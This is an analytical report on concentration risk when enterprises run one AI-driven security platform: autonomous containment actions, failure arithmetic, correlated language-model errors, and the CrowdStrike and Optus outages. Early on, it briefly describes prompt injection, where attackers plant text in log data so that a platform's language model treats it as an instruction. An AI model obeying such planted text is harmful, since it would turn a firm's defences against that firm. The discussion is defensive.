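# Concentration risk in AI-driven security platforms for enterprise networks

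## What an AI security platform decides, and why firms use one for everything

An AI security platform is software that collects security data from across a network, uses AI to judge it, and can act on the result. Its actions range from moving one email out of an inbox to cutting a machine off from the network, disabling an employee's account or changing a firewall rule. Companies have long bought separate products for these jobs and paid people to carry findings from one to the next. Many now do all of this with a single platform from a supplier such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks.

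Using one platform for everything creates concentration risk, the risk that many functions fail together because they depend on one system or supplier. In the worst case, the platform is a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone stops or endangers the whole system. How close a firm comes to that depends largely on what it lets the platform decide. A single alert can illustrate most of those decisions.

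### One suspicious login

The example firm is an invented company with 10,000 devices. One platform runs its five security functions: endpoint security (the protection of laptops and servers), identity (accounts and logins), email, firewall and cloud security. The firm also practises segmentation, dividing its network into ten segments of 1,000 devices each so that access to one gives no access to the others.

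A payroll clerk signs in from the office at 9 a.m. Forty minutes later, someone signs in to the same account from another continent and sets up an inbox rule that hides every message containing the word "invoice". Attackers commonly set up rules like this to prepare for payment fraud.

The platform already holds the traces. Its log store, called a SIEM (security information and event management), receives the sign-in record from the identity service and the new rule from the mail service. A small program on each laptop and server, called EDR (endpoint detection and response), records what software runs and what it connects to, and can isolate the machine on command.

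Neither event means much alone. Employees use services that disguise their location, and many people write odd inbox rules. The platform links the two because they involve the same account within a few minutes. Products that combine evidence this way across devices, accounts, email and cloud services are called extended detection and response (XDR). In its documentation of a feature called automatic attack disruption, Microsoft says its Defender platform merges such signals into one incident and then identifies which accounts and machines the attacker controls.

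The platform then makes a judgement. Microsoft uses a mix of models for this: graph models, which represent accounts and devices as a web of connections, along with decision trees, neural networks and small language models. Attackers write some of the data, so where a language model reads it, they can try prompt injection, which means placing text in the data so that the model treats it as an instruction.

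The models' output is a verdict with a degree of confidence attached. For containment actions, meaning steps that limit an attack, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account, Microsoft puts its confidence at 99% or higher and defines confidence as precision:

precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

At exactly 99% precision, a platform that took 300 containment actions in a year at the example firm would wrongly contain about three users or machines. Precision doesn't count the attacks that the platform missed. Microsoft calculated the figure itself from its production data as a whole, and the figure may not hold at a company whose staff travel constantly.

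For the payroll account, the obvious response is to disable it, end its open sessions and force a new password. Software that runs such steps automatically, called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), existed well before the current AI products, and firms typically wrote its rules themselves. With attack disruption, the supplier's models and researchers instead determine when there is enough evidence to act. The customer mostly chooses which devices and accounts to exempt, though Microsoft advises against exemptions.

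Disabling an account requires powerful credentials. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, Defender by default acts through the LocalSystem account of the domain controller, the server that holds a Windows network's accounts and checks its passwords. For accounts that exist only in the cloud, it uses an application that Microsoft manages. Connections to Okta, another identity service, and to Amazon's cloud are in preview. This access makes the platform part of the firm's control plane, meaning the consoles, accounts and interfaces used to configure and command many systems at once.

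This is in tension with least privilege, the principle of giving each person or program only the permissions that its task needs. A program that may have to disable any account needs power over every account, and LocalSystem on a domain controller can do much more than disable accounts, though customers can substitute an account with narrower permissions. The connections that the platform uses to stop an intruder also determine its blast radius, the set of systems that a failed or compromised component can damage.

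Finally, the platform records what it did. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, Defender tags the incident, puts a yellow banner across its page and lists the action in a log called the Action center. From that log, staff in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them, can re-enable the account. Some firms run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account, and Microsoft warns that such a script can re-enable the account the attacker was using in the middle of an attack.

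### Advice, approval and acting alone

Even if everything up to the verdict were identical at two firms, the outcome for the payroll clerk could differ depending on how much autonomy each firm has given the platform.

A platform that only advises moves the login to the top of a queue and perhaps suggests a response, and an analyst does the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian government's cyber security agency, describes a security operations centre that works this way in its May 2026 guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*. The platform correlates the data, suppresses false alarms and shows analysts the incidents that matter.

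Under human approval, a platform prepares a containment action but runs it only after a named person accepts it. Defender's "semi" setting for investigating devices holds every proposed remedy as pending until staff decide, according to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*.

A platform that acts alone disables the account and informs the staff afterwards. Such a platform is, or contains, an automated agent, which is a program that chooses and carries out actions with its own credentials. In security platforms, the agent is usually built on a language model.

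Microsoft has been pushing customers towards full automation for years. *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021), a company blog post, announced that customers who had opted into preview features would move from approving remedies first to having them applied automatically by default. Full automation is now the recommended setting. The names of the settings can also mislead. A firm that selects "semi" for a group of devices still gets attack disruption without manual approval, and to exempt the group it must choose "no automated response". Staff at the example firm could easily spend a year believing that a person approves everything.

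Several 2026 products act on their own. In July, Blackpoint Cyber, which monitors customers' networks for attacks, released an agent that handles almost exactly the payroll clerk's case. *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) reported that the agent watches Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts for signs such as stolen login tokens and "impossible travel", two sign-ins too far apart for one person to have made.

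| Product | What it may do without approval | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, automatic attack disruption | Block traffic to and from a device; isolate a device (preview); disable an account; bar an account from protected devices without disabling it | Isolation is temporary and covers only devices in the incident; staff can undo every action |
| Microsoft, vulnerability shielding (preview) | Apply temporary protection to unpatched systems during an attack | Meant to choose the narrowest protection that works; on by default |
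| Blackpoint Cyber, AI SOC Agent | Suspend an account, force a password reset, end active sessions | Acts only above a confidence threshold; other cases go to an analyst |

The row on vulnerability shielding comes from Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a November announcement, and the last row from Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*. Automatic isolation works only on end-user workstations, not servers, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026). Another Defender feature, "predictive shielding", restricts accounts whose passwords an attacker has probably stolen, before anyone has misused the accounts. The payroll clerk could therefore lose access because of something that happened on a shared machine.

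Blackpoint Cyber (2026) reports that its agent contains threats in under two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best. Its launch documents do not include the rate at which the agent wrongly suspends accounts, which a buyer would want at least as much. The Australian Signals Directorate would limit autonomous action to steps that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Suspending one account arguably meets that standard, but suspending every account in a segment because of one bad inference would not, even though each suspension is reversible.

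### Why firms consolidate

The argument for a single platform usually starts with the number of security tools firms already run. The average organisation has 83, from 29 vendors, according to *Capturing the cybersecurity dividend*, a January 2025 report by the IBM Institute for Business Value. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a security platform, co-wrote the report, and the company's president signed the foreword with the head of IBM's consulting arm. The figures come from a survey of 1,000 executives in 18 countries between July and September 2024, according to IBM's announcement of the results (IBM, 2025).

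With this many tools, the evidence of a single incident can be split between them. If the example firm bought its five functions separately, the identity tool would record the strange login and the email tool would record the strange inbox rule, and each might rate its own half as minor. Linking every pair of tools directly takes n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is ten for five tools and 406 for one tool from each of 29 vendors. No firm builds all of those, and somebody has to maintain and secure each one it does build.

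Suppliers emphasize this point. CrowdStrike, known for endpoint security, agreed in November 2026 to buy Zscaler, which controls access to networks and applications, for $43.9 billion. The two companies already had 16 product integrations, and Kerravala (2026), in *CrowdStrike's Zscaler deal is a $44B vote for platformization*, treats the purchase as evidence that even close partners cannot integrate well enough from outside. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that attackers are "exploiting the seams and the gaps between companies' integrations". Kurtz has a commercial interest in this argument, and companies buy one another for many reasons, so the deal is weak support for it. The technical case is stronger, because an AI agent that starts on a laptop and reaches across the network for data leaves part of its trail in each company's product.

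Speed is the other major reason, and it has become more pressing as attackers use AI. Microsoft counts 1,413 vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026 alone and says attackers can exploit a new one within hours, while organisations often need days or weeks to install the patch. Kerravala says a real platform has one dataset and one policy engine, so a detection on a laptop changes what the network permits "without a person in the middle". This makes the response faster, but it also means a mistaken detection can change network access without anyone checking it first.

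Staffing is another reason to use one platform. In the IBM survey, 74% of executives agreed that their security operators' workload was excessive. That measures workload rather than unfilled posts, but both give a firm reason to consolidate, because a small team cannot watch 83 tools. Blackpoint markets its agent partly as a way to take on more clients without hiring.

It is harder to say how much of the promised improvement comes from the platform. The IBM Institute for Business Value reports that "platformized" organisations detect incidents 72 days sooner on average and contain them 84 days sooner. This is a correlation based on a loose index, for which executives scored their own organisations on four criteria, including how well and how regularly they remove outdated tools. A firm that does that diligently is probably well run in other ways, and would likely catch intruders sooner with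 any set of products. Differences of 72 and 84 days also have little to do with whether software disables an account in 21 seconds or an analyst does it in twenty minutes. They more plausibly reflect intrusions that nobody noticed for months, where shared data could well help but autonomous action is irrelevant.

Some firms become dependent on one supplier and get little in return. In Computer Weekly's *Platformisation or platform theatre?*, John Bruce, security chief at a Microsoft partner, uses the term "integration theatre" for bundles sold as platforms whose parts share no data model. He asks vendors to show, on a live system, that a compromised identity triggers the quarantine of the user's device in under a minute. A firm that buys a bundle that fails this test still relies on one supplier for five functions.

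Once a firm uses a platform for some of its security work, it faces steady pressure to give the platform more. Microsoft's attack disruption can detect and respond to an attack only if the relevant Microsoft product is deployed, so Microsoft tells customers that wider deployment brings greater coverage. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) describes the consequence as "more context creates more authority" and adds that only the customer knows which of its machines and processes matter most. A platform may lack that knowledge even if it has every log in the company.

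### One firm's decisions, many firms' supplier

Concentration here can mean that one firm relies on a single system for many decisions, or that many firms rely on a single supplier. The example firm has the first kind, because the same platform judges its logins, emails and network traffic and acts on all of them. Either kind can exist without the other. A bank that built its own platform would have all its decisions in one system that no other firm used. A firm with five suppliers for five functions has spread out its decisions, but its endpoint supplier may serve thousands of other companies. A fault at that supplier reaches all of them on the same day, as happened in July 2024 when a CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices.

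A firm can divide its own functions between systems or narrow what each system may do, but it cannot reduce the number of other companies that rely on its supplier. In a widespread failure, it will compete with those companies for the same support staff and outside specialists.

A firm can also end up with a single supplier without choosing to. According to Kerravala, CrowdStrike and Zscaler share more than 2,000 customers. These customers bought endpoint security and network access from separate suppliers, but they will have one supplier for both once the deal closes, which CrowdStrike and Zscaler expect between August 2027 and January 2028. The products may stay technically separate for some time after that because integrating them will take considerable work, but the contracts, the support organisation and eventually the policy engine will be combined.

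The number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of how independent a firm's tools are. Several supposedly separate components can fail for one shared reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. If the example firm replaced its platform with five tools from five suppliers, but its administrators signed in to all five through one identity service, an outage of that service would lock them out of every tool at once.

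## When one platform is a single point of failure

Whether the example firm is safer with one platform or five separate tools depends on how often each product fails and what else fails with it. A small calculation helps separate these two factors. Its failure rates are invented, so only the pattern in the results matters.

Suppose a firm uses five tools, each with a 4% chance of failing in a given year, where failing means an outage or breach serious enough to leave the tool's function unprotected for a while. If the tools fail independently, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%. The chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. On average the firm loses 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 functions a year.

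Suppose the single platform has a failure rate of 2%, which generously assumes that a large supplier builds it better and the firm's staff can look after one product properly. The average loss falls to 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 functions a year. But every failure disables all five functions, so in one year out of fifty the firm has no working security tools.

| | Five independent tools | One platform |
|---|---|---|
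| At least one function lost | 18.5% of years | 2% of years |
| Two or more lost | 1.5% of years | 2% of years |
| All five lost | 0.00001% of years | 2% of years |
| Average functions lost per year | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The platform's average loss is lower only because its annual failure rate is assumed to be 2%. At 4%, it would lose an average of 0.20 functions a year, the same as the five tools, but each failure would take out all its functions at once.

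Losing five functions together is probably more than five times as bad as losing one, which an average also fails to reflect. If the endpoint tool fails while identity and firewall still work, staff can lock an intruder's account and block the traffic, but if nothing works they may not notice the intruder. On these figures, the platform becomes the worse choice once losing everything together is more than ten times as bad as losing one function. But the calculation leaves out the platform's main benefit, which is combining evidence from all five functions. Five separate tools could all be working and still miss the attack on the payroll clerk, because none of them holds enough of the evidence.

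### What a single breach opens

The table assumes that a failed tool harms only its own function. That is often true of outages and often false of break-ins.

If each of the five tools holds an administrator's credentials for the domain controller, an intruder who breaches any one of them can reach the whole firm. The separate tools are clearly worse in this case, because such a breach happens in 18.5% of years with five tools and 2% with the platform. To match the platform, each tool would have to fail in only 0.4% of years, a tenth of the assumed rate. A sixth tool would raise the firm's risk to 21.7%.

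If each tool can act only in its own area, the table's figures hold and the platform's worst case is far worse than that of the separate tools. The same is true where one tool can take over another's job, because the firm loses that function only when both fail.

Most firms probably have security tools that are separate in some ways and connected in others. If five tools share an administrator account, an attacker who takes it over can reach all of them, even though a crash at the firewall supplier wouldn't stop the email filter. A platform is a single point of failure for a function if nothing else can do that job while it is down, and for the whole firm if its credentials give access to everything.

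### Two controls with a shared weakness

Backing up one tool with another may protect less than their individual failure rates suggest. If two controls each fail in 4% of years, and fail independently, both fail in 0.04² = 0.16% of years, or once in 625. But Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, says that the assumption of independence is "rarely (probably never) justified".

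Engineers usually correct for common-cause failure with a number called β (beta), the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also takes out its partner. With p as the failure probability of each control:

joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers the years in which a shared cause disables both controls. The squared term covers the years in which failures with separate causes coincide. With p = 4% and β = 10%, the terms are 0.40% and 0.13%, for a total of 0.53%. The total is more than three times the figure for full independence, and three quarters of it comes from the shared cause.

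Better products reduce joint failures less when the controls share faults. If the firm replaced both controls with ones that fail in only 2% of years, and β stayed at 10%, joint failures would fall from 0.53% to 0.23%. If the controls failed independently, joint failures would fall to a quarter of the old level. Littlewood adds that β may rise, because the work that makes each component more reliable may remove mostly the faults that they don't share.

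Field data suggest that engineers tend to guess β too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Their estimates of β ranged from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups. Littlewood cites older data with values between 7% and 40%.

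| β | Years in which both controls fail (4% each) |
|---|---|
| 0 (full independence) | 0.16% |
| 5% (lowest handbook value, oil and gas) | 0.34% |
| 10% | 0.53% |
| 20% (fire dampers) | 0.90% |
| 40% (top of the range that Littlewood cites) | 1.66% |
| 100% (one control in all but name) | 4.00% |

When β is about 49%, the two controls fail together as often as the hypothetical platform fails. At lower values of β, two mediocre controls still protect a single function better than one good control.

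These values describe valves, dampers and detectors, and software may well be worse. Littlewood points to an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who obtained 27 separately written versions of the same program and found the same faults in several of them. The programmers had not copied from one another, but they made the same mistakes because some inputs are hard for everybody.

Two attack detectors can miss the same attacks more often than their individual miss rates suggest. Suppose 90% of attacks are familiar and each detector misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are unfamiliar and each detector misses 31% of those. Each detector then misses 4% of attacks overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.31² = 0.97% of attacks, about six times the 0.16% that multiplying 4% by 4% gives. This happens because an attack that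 one detector misses is more likely to be unfamiliar, so the other detector is more likely to miss it too.

By the same reasoning, two detectors can do better than independent ones if their methods differ so much that the tenth of attacks each finds hard is easy for the other. Each still misses 4% of attacks, but together they miss only 0.07%. Littlewood proves that forcing designs to differ in this way can, in theory, beat the independent case. A firm has to measure whether a particular pair of products achieves this.

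*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. Ghanem designed this ratio for AI models that write software and AI models that check it, but it also applies to attack detectors. If the example firm staged 500 attacks and each of two detectors missed 20, independent failures would produce an average of 0.8 joint misses. Eight joint misses would give a ratio of 10. The test covers only attacks that the firm thought to stage, so it is unlikely to include the ones that nobody expects.

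### Two products, one language model

Security products from different suppliers can fail together because they use the same language model, which the buyer may not know. Suppose the example firm runs two email filters from different suppliers, each failing in 4% of years, and both suppliers pass suspicious messages to the same model. Suppose also that the model's misjudgements cause half of each filter's failures, and that it misjudges the same messages in both products. Then β is 50% and both filters fail in 2.04% of years. That is roughly the failure rate of the invented platform, even though the firm pays for two products. The true figure would likely be lower, because suppliers give the model different instructions and add different checks.

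The obvious remedy is to choose a filter that uses another developer's model. How much this helps depends on whether different models make the same mistakes, which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When both models in a pair answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one public leaderboard and 42% on another. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33% and about 13%, respectively. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve.

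In one unusual case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A firm that bought one product based on each would reasonably have believed that the two would make different mistakes.

The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, so it would be a mistake to use it in the formula as β, which concerns how often they fail together. The measure is useless for a verdict with only two options, malicious or harmless, because two wrong models always agree.

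The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a simulated job market with 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to interview the top quarter of applicants, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the models' choices had been independent, 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt poor candidates for any job, but the gap is very large. Similarly, an attack that one model classifies as harmless could also get past several others.

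Studies in other fields also suggest that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models presumably also lowered the vote's score, but the result suggests that polling more models may not fix a doubtful verdict.

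None of these tests involved security alerts, but the likely reasons for the overlap also apply to security products. Developers train models on much of the same public text and with similar methods. They also build small models by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's output. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that distillation can pass the larger model's exploitable flaws to every small model built from it. Ghanem concludes that two legally and financially separate organisations can still have the same blind spots if they license one model or train on the same data. Ghanem labels the broader claim, that AI models which build, defend and test software all fail together, as a hypothesis.

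Adding a check that uses no language model probably helps more than adding a second language model. A fixed rule that flags any new inbox rule that hides emails containing the word "invoice" would catch the payroll attack however persuasive the attacker's emails were, but it would catch nothing else. Ghanem accepts that conventional tools restore independence only for the kinds of fault they cover.

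Diversity is also a poor reason to accept a bad model. In the simulated job market, employers as a group hired best when they used the newest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

### The monoculture debate

Security specialists argued about the same trade-off long before language models. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) criticized the dominance of Microsoft's products as itself a security risk. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote that report, restates its reasoning in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), arguing that if everyone runs the same software, one exploit can affect everyone.

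Daniel Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @stake after co-writing the report, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Critics objected to the report's argument within weeks. The analyst firm RedMonk, in *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003), accepted that a varied network might better survive a rare mass failure, but pointed out that its IT staff would have more vulnerabilities to monitor.

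The arithmetic above treats breaches as random events, which is a weakness because attackers choose their targets. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, described a "monoculture penalty" in which a common product attracts more attackers and an infection spreads faster when most machines run the same software. On that view, a platform's failure rate depends partly on how many other firms have bought it, and a firm that chose a small supplier's product with a 2% failure rate could see that rate rise as the product became popular.

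The most careful reply came from Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, who wrote that the conventional view "oversimplifies and misleads". They had set out the case in more detail in a workshop report for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorts attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit:

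- Configuration attacks exploit errors by whoever set up the machine. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one configuration with great care, while in a varied network some machine is almost certain to have a bad one.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. Uniformity hurts, because every machine has the same flaw.
- Trust attacks exploit the access that machines in a network grant one another. Variety hurts, because the attacker can pick whichever machine is easiest to break and go on from there.

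The workshop participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, and the report recommended that the Air Force go ahead. It predicted that attackers would turn to technology attacks once the easy openings had closed. To counter those, it proposed automated diversity, in which each computer randomly rearranges details such as the layout of a program in memory. An exploit written for one arrangement then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. The report acknowledged that this protection works only with some probability and turns break-ins into outages, and that the workshop had been given no data on how common each kind of attack was.

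For the example firm, much of this favours the platform. Five consoles mean five chances to leave a default password or an overly broad permission in place. The trust attack is the earlier 18.5% case, where a breach of any one tool exposes the whole firm.

Randomisation, the remedy for technology attacks, transfers less well. Rearranging memory may protect the platform's ordinary code, but it does not change how a language model interprets a misleading log entry. The workshop report itself says that randomisation cannot stop attacks that use an interface as designed, and prompt injection is arguably one of them. Randomisation also turns break-ins into crashes, which is a doubtful improvement when a crash of the platform takes down all five security functions.

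In his 2010 essay, Schneier moved some way towards the other side. He wrote that diversity costs money and requires expertise, that "two is little better than one", and that an attacker can enter a varied network through its weakest part. He also noted that the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion potential victims, because supposedly identical computers differ in their settings, patches and surroundings.

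That last observation is weaker for a platform whose supplier runs the same models for all its customers from the cloud. "Two is little better than one" is about how many computers a single exploit can reach. It is wrong for one firm with a backup control on the figures above, where a second control cut the failure rate from 4% to 0.53%. Much of the disagreement arises because Geer and colleagues were worried about the whole population of computers, while Birman and Schneider were advising a single buyer on how to run its own.

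### Who argues for and against consolidation today

Nearly everyone in the current debate has something to sell. Nirav Shah, a senior vice president at F5, argues for a single platform in CyberScoop's *AI-adaptable security platforms are critical for autonomous decision-making*. Shah says that firms need to discover the AI agents on their networks, set limits on them and monitor them continuously, and that these capabilities "should not be a point product". F5 sells such a platform and paid for the article.

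The point about discovery is sound, since a firm can't set limits on agents it doesn't know about. But Shah addresses how well the parts work together when they are running, not what happens to a customer when the platform fails. Judging by the arithmetic, the platform seems weakest there. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have the same commercial interest.

Check Point, which sells security products, argues in its blog post *Monoculture* that bringing in different products can "radically increase cyber resilience". But it concedes that an attack that fails against one platform might succeed against another, which is Birman and Schneider's objection to diversity.

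The most useful proposal comes from the chief product officer of GCX Managed Services, in TechRadar's *Why cybersecurity needs hybrid AI, not platform consolidation*. It would send all security data to one central AI system for detection but keep the identity system and the backups separate from it. GCX has a commercial interest in this approach, because customers with several systems to run are more likely to buy its managed services than customers with one.

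The calculation still favors a separate identity tool. If the platform runs four functions at its 2% annual failure rate and the identity tool fails at 4%, the average loss rises slightly, from 0.10 functions a year to 0.12. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing all five functions in a year falls from 2% to 0.08%. Even if one in ten of the platform's failures also took down the identity tool, the chance would be about 0.27%. Few other changes to the example firm's design would reduce this risk as much while adding so little to the average loss.

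Removing the platform's power over the identity system slows the response to an attack. The platform stopped the payroll fraud by disabling an account, which it could do only because it had that power. Without it, a firm has to lock the account another way, and the intruder can keep using the account until someone does. A firm can instead keep a narrow connection that lets the platform suspend one account at a time. This keeps most of the speed but gives up some of the independence assumed in calculating the 0.08% figure.

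## Faulty updates and wrong automated actions

A security platform can do serious damage without an attacker. Its supplier can send a defective file to every customer's machines at once. The software can also run as designed but misclassify harmless activity as an attack and use its privileges to shut down something the company needs. Security platforms are unusually exposed to both problems because they have deep access to nearly every machine and their suppliers update them constantly.

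### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its endpoint security product. About 8.5 million of them crashed, and many could not restart. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters around the world lost the use of their systems that day.

The file contained matching rules that engineers had written, so an AI decision did not cause the failure. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes such rules as "separate and distinct" from the AI models that run on each machine.

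CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. Full releases contain code and AI models, and go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification programme. Between releases, the company sends out lighter files that let Falcon recognise new attack techniques without new code. Each file holds criteria for a fixed list of fields, and a component called the Content Interpreter compares these criteria with activity on the machine.

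In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a list of fields for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Its definition had 21 fields, but the code on the machine supplied only 20 values. The mismatch was harmless for months because every file used a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts anything, so the interpreter never looked up the missing value. One of the rules sent out on 19 July had a specific criterion in that position. The interpreter tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed the machine.

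Several checks had missed the mismatch. The 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the later stress test used criteria designed to match any value. A program called the Content Validator compared the July file with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and not with the code. The tool engineers used to write the rules relied on the same definition. This was a common-cause failure, because the safeguards shared the same wrong assumption.

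When an ordinary program reads invalid memory, it usually closes and the computer keeps running. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same error crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike loads that part early in start-up to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs. When a crashed machine restarted, Falcon read the faulty file again and the machine crashed again, often before it could download a correction.

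CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and machines that started up after that were fine. Some of the others recovered after several restarts on a wired connection, but staff had to start many in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to enter a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies had stored those keys on servers that had also crashed. By 29 July, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its usual number of Windows machines online.

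Customers bore most of the cost. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of that. CrowdStrike's standard terms limit its liability to the fees a customer has paid, though large customers may have negotiated better terms.

### Why Delta recovered later

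American Airlines had largely recovered by that evening, and United took about three days. Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days, affecting at least 1.3 million passengers, and did not return to normal until 25 July. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, put the cost at about $550 million.

Part of the difference was the number of machines to repair. Delta said that its staff had to reset about 40,000 servers by hand. It also said that 60% of its most important systems ran on Windows, including backups, which give little protection if the same update crashes them.

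But repairs caused only the first part of the delay. Delta's crew-tracking software was running again by about 11 a.m. on the first day, but it could not work through the backlog of changes. Pilots and flight attendants were in the wrong cities. Those who reached a gate often hit their legal limit on working hours before the rest of the crew arrived, so Delta cancelled the flight, leaving more people and aircraft out of place the next day. When a company estimates its exposure, the time needed to restart its computers is therefore a minimum, and the business may take several times as long to recover.

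Delta and its suppliers still disagree about who was responsible. Bastian said the airline suffered more because it relied more heavily on CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Both companies blamed Delta's old technology and said Delta had turned down their help, while Delta said the offers came too late. The other airlines' faster recovery suggests that Delta's systems contributed a good deal to its slow recovery, but that does not excuse the update. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed Delta's claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to go ahead, noting Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike could have found the error by testing the file on a single computer. The allegation is plausible because, by CrowdStrike's own technical account, a machine with the file would crash the next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe.

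### Staged release

Most of CrowdStrike's fixes address this particular bug. Within about a week, the company had added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list and changed its build tools to reject a mismatch in the number of fields. It also began testing every field with real criteria and testing every new set of rules before release.

Staged release is more useful against bugs nobody anticipated. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group first, then to progressively larger groups. After each step it waits and collects data on crashes and false alarms, and it can withdraw the rules if something looks wrong. Customers can also choose where and when they receive new rules, which they previously could not delay.

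The benefit depends on the size of the first group and on how reliably it reveals a defect. Suppose a defect disables every machine it reaches. Let N be the number of machines, f the share in the first group, and d the chance that somebody notices the defect before the update goes to everyone else:

expected machines lost = N × (d × f + (1 − d))

If the example firm updates 1% of its machines first and has a 95% chance of noticing a defect before updating the rest, the expected loss is 10,000 × (0.0095 + 0.05), or 595 machines. Without stages, the firm would lose all 10,000. Shrinking the first group to 0.1% only reduces the expected loss to about 510, because most of it comes from defects that nobody notices in time. Raising the chance of noticing to 99%, with the first group still at 1%, reduces it to 199.

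An update that makes the platform miss a certain kind of attack would be much harder to spot than a crash like the one in July 2024. Test machines would keep working, and the consoles would show fewer alerts, which operators could mistake for a drop in attacks.

Waiting is also risky, because attackers can exploit a new weakness within hours. A company that holds these files back for a day leaves most of its machines without the new protection during that time. Customer control also works less well if every company waits for others to go first, because few machines are then left on which to discover a fault. A sensible compromise is probably to delay updates longest on the servers the business most depends on and to install them quickly on ordinary laptops.

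### The Optus firewall upgrade

An outage at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, shows how staged changes can fail when nobody measures the right thing. On 18 September 2025, engineers from Optus's contractor Nokia were upgrading 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades went well, but the sixteenth blocked calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, for almost 14 hours across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales.

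No AI was at fault in the Optus outage either. Kerry Schott, who reviewed the outage for the Optus board, identified ten mistakes by Optus and Nokia staff. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineering blog post, quotes the review at length. An engineer who doubted the procedure isolated the firewall as a precaution before upgrading it, but nobody diverted the traffic that normally passed through it. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls.

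Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls in the affected area failed, and links two deaths to calls that did not connect. Early reports had counted four deaths among people who tried to call, although police thought the delay had probably not caused one of those deaths.

Both companies received alerts during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed that the upgrade had set off a false alarm, and Optus's engineers asked Nokia about their alerts but did not investigate further. The checks after the upgrade missed the rising rate of failed calls. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in one region. The example firm could easily miss a local failure in the same way. If a wrong containment action blocked 75% of logins in one of its ten equal segments, company-wide logins would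 fall by only 7.5%, which staff could mistake for a slow morning.

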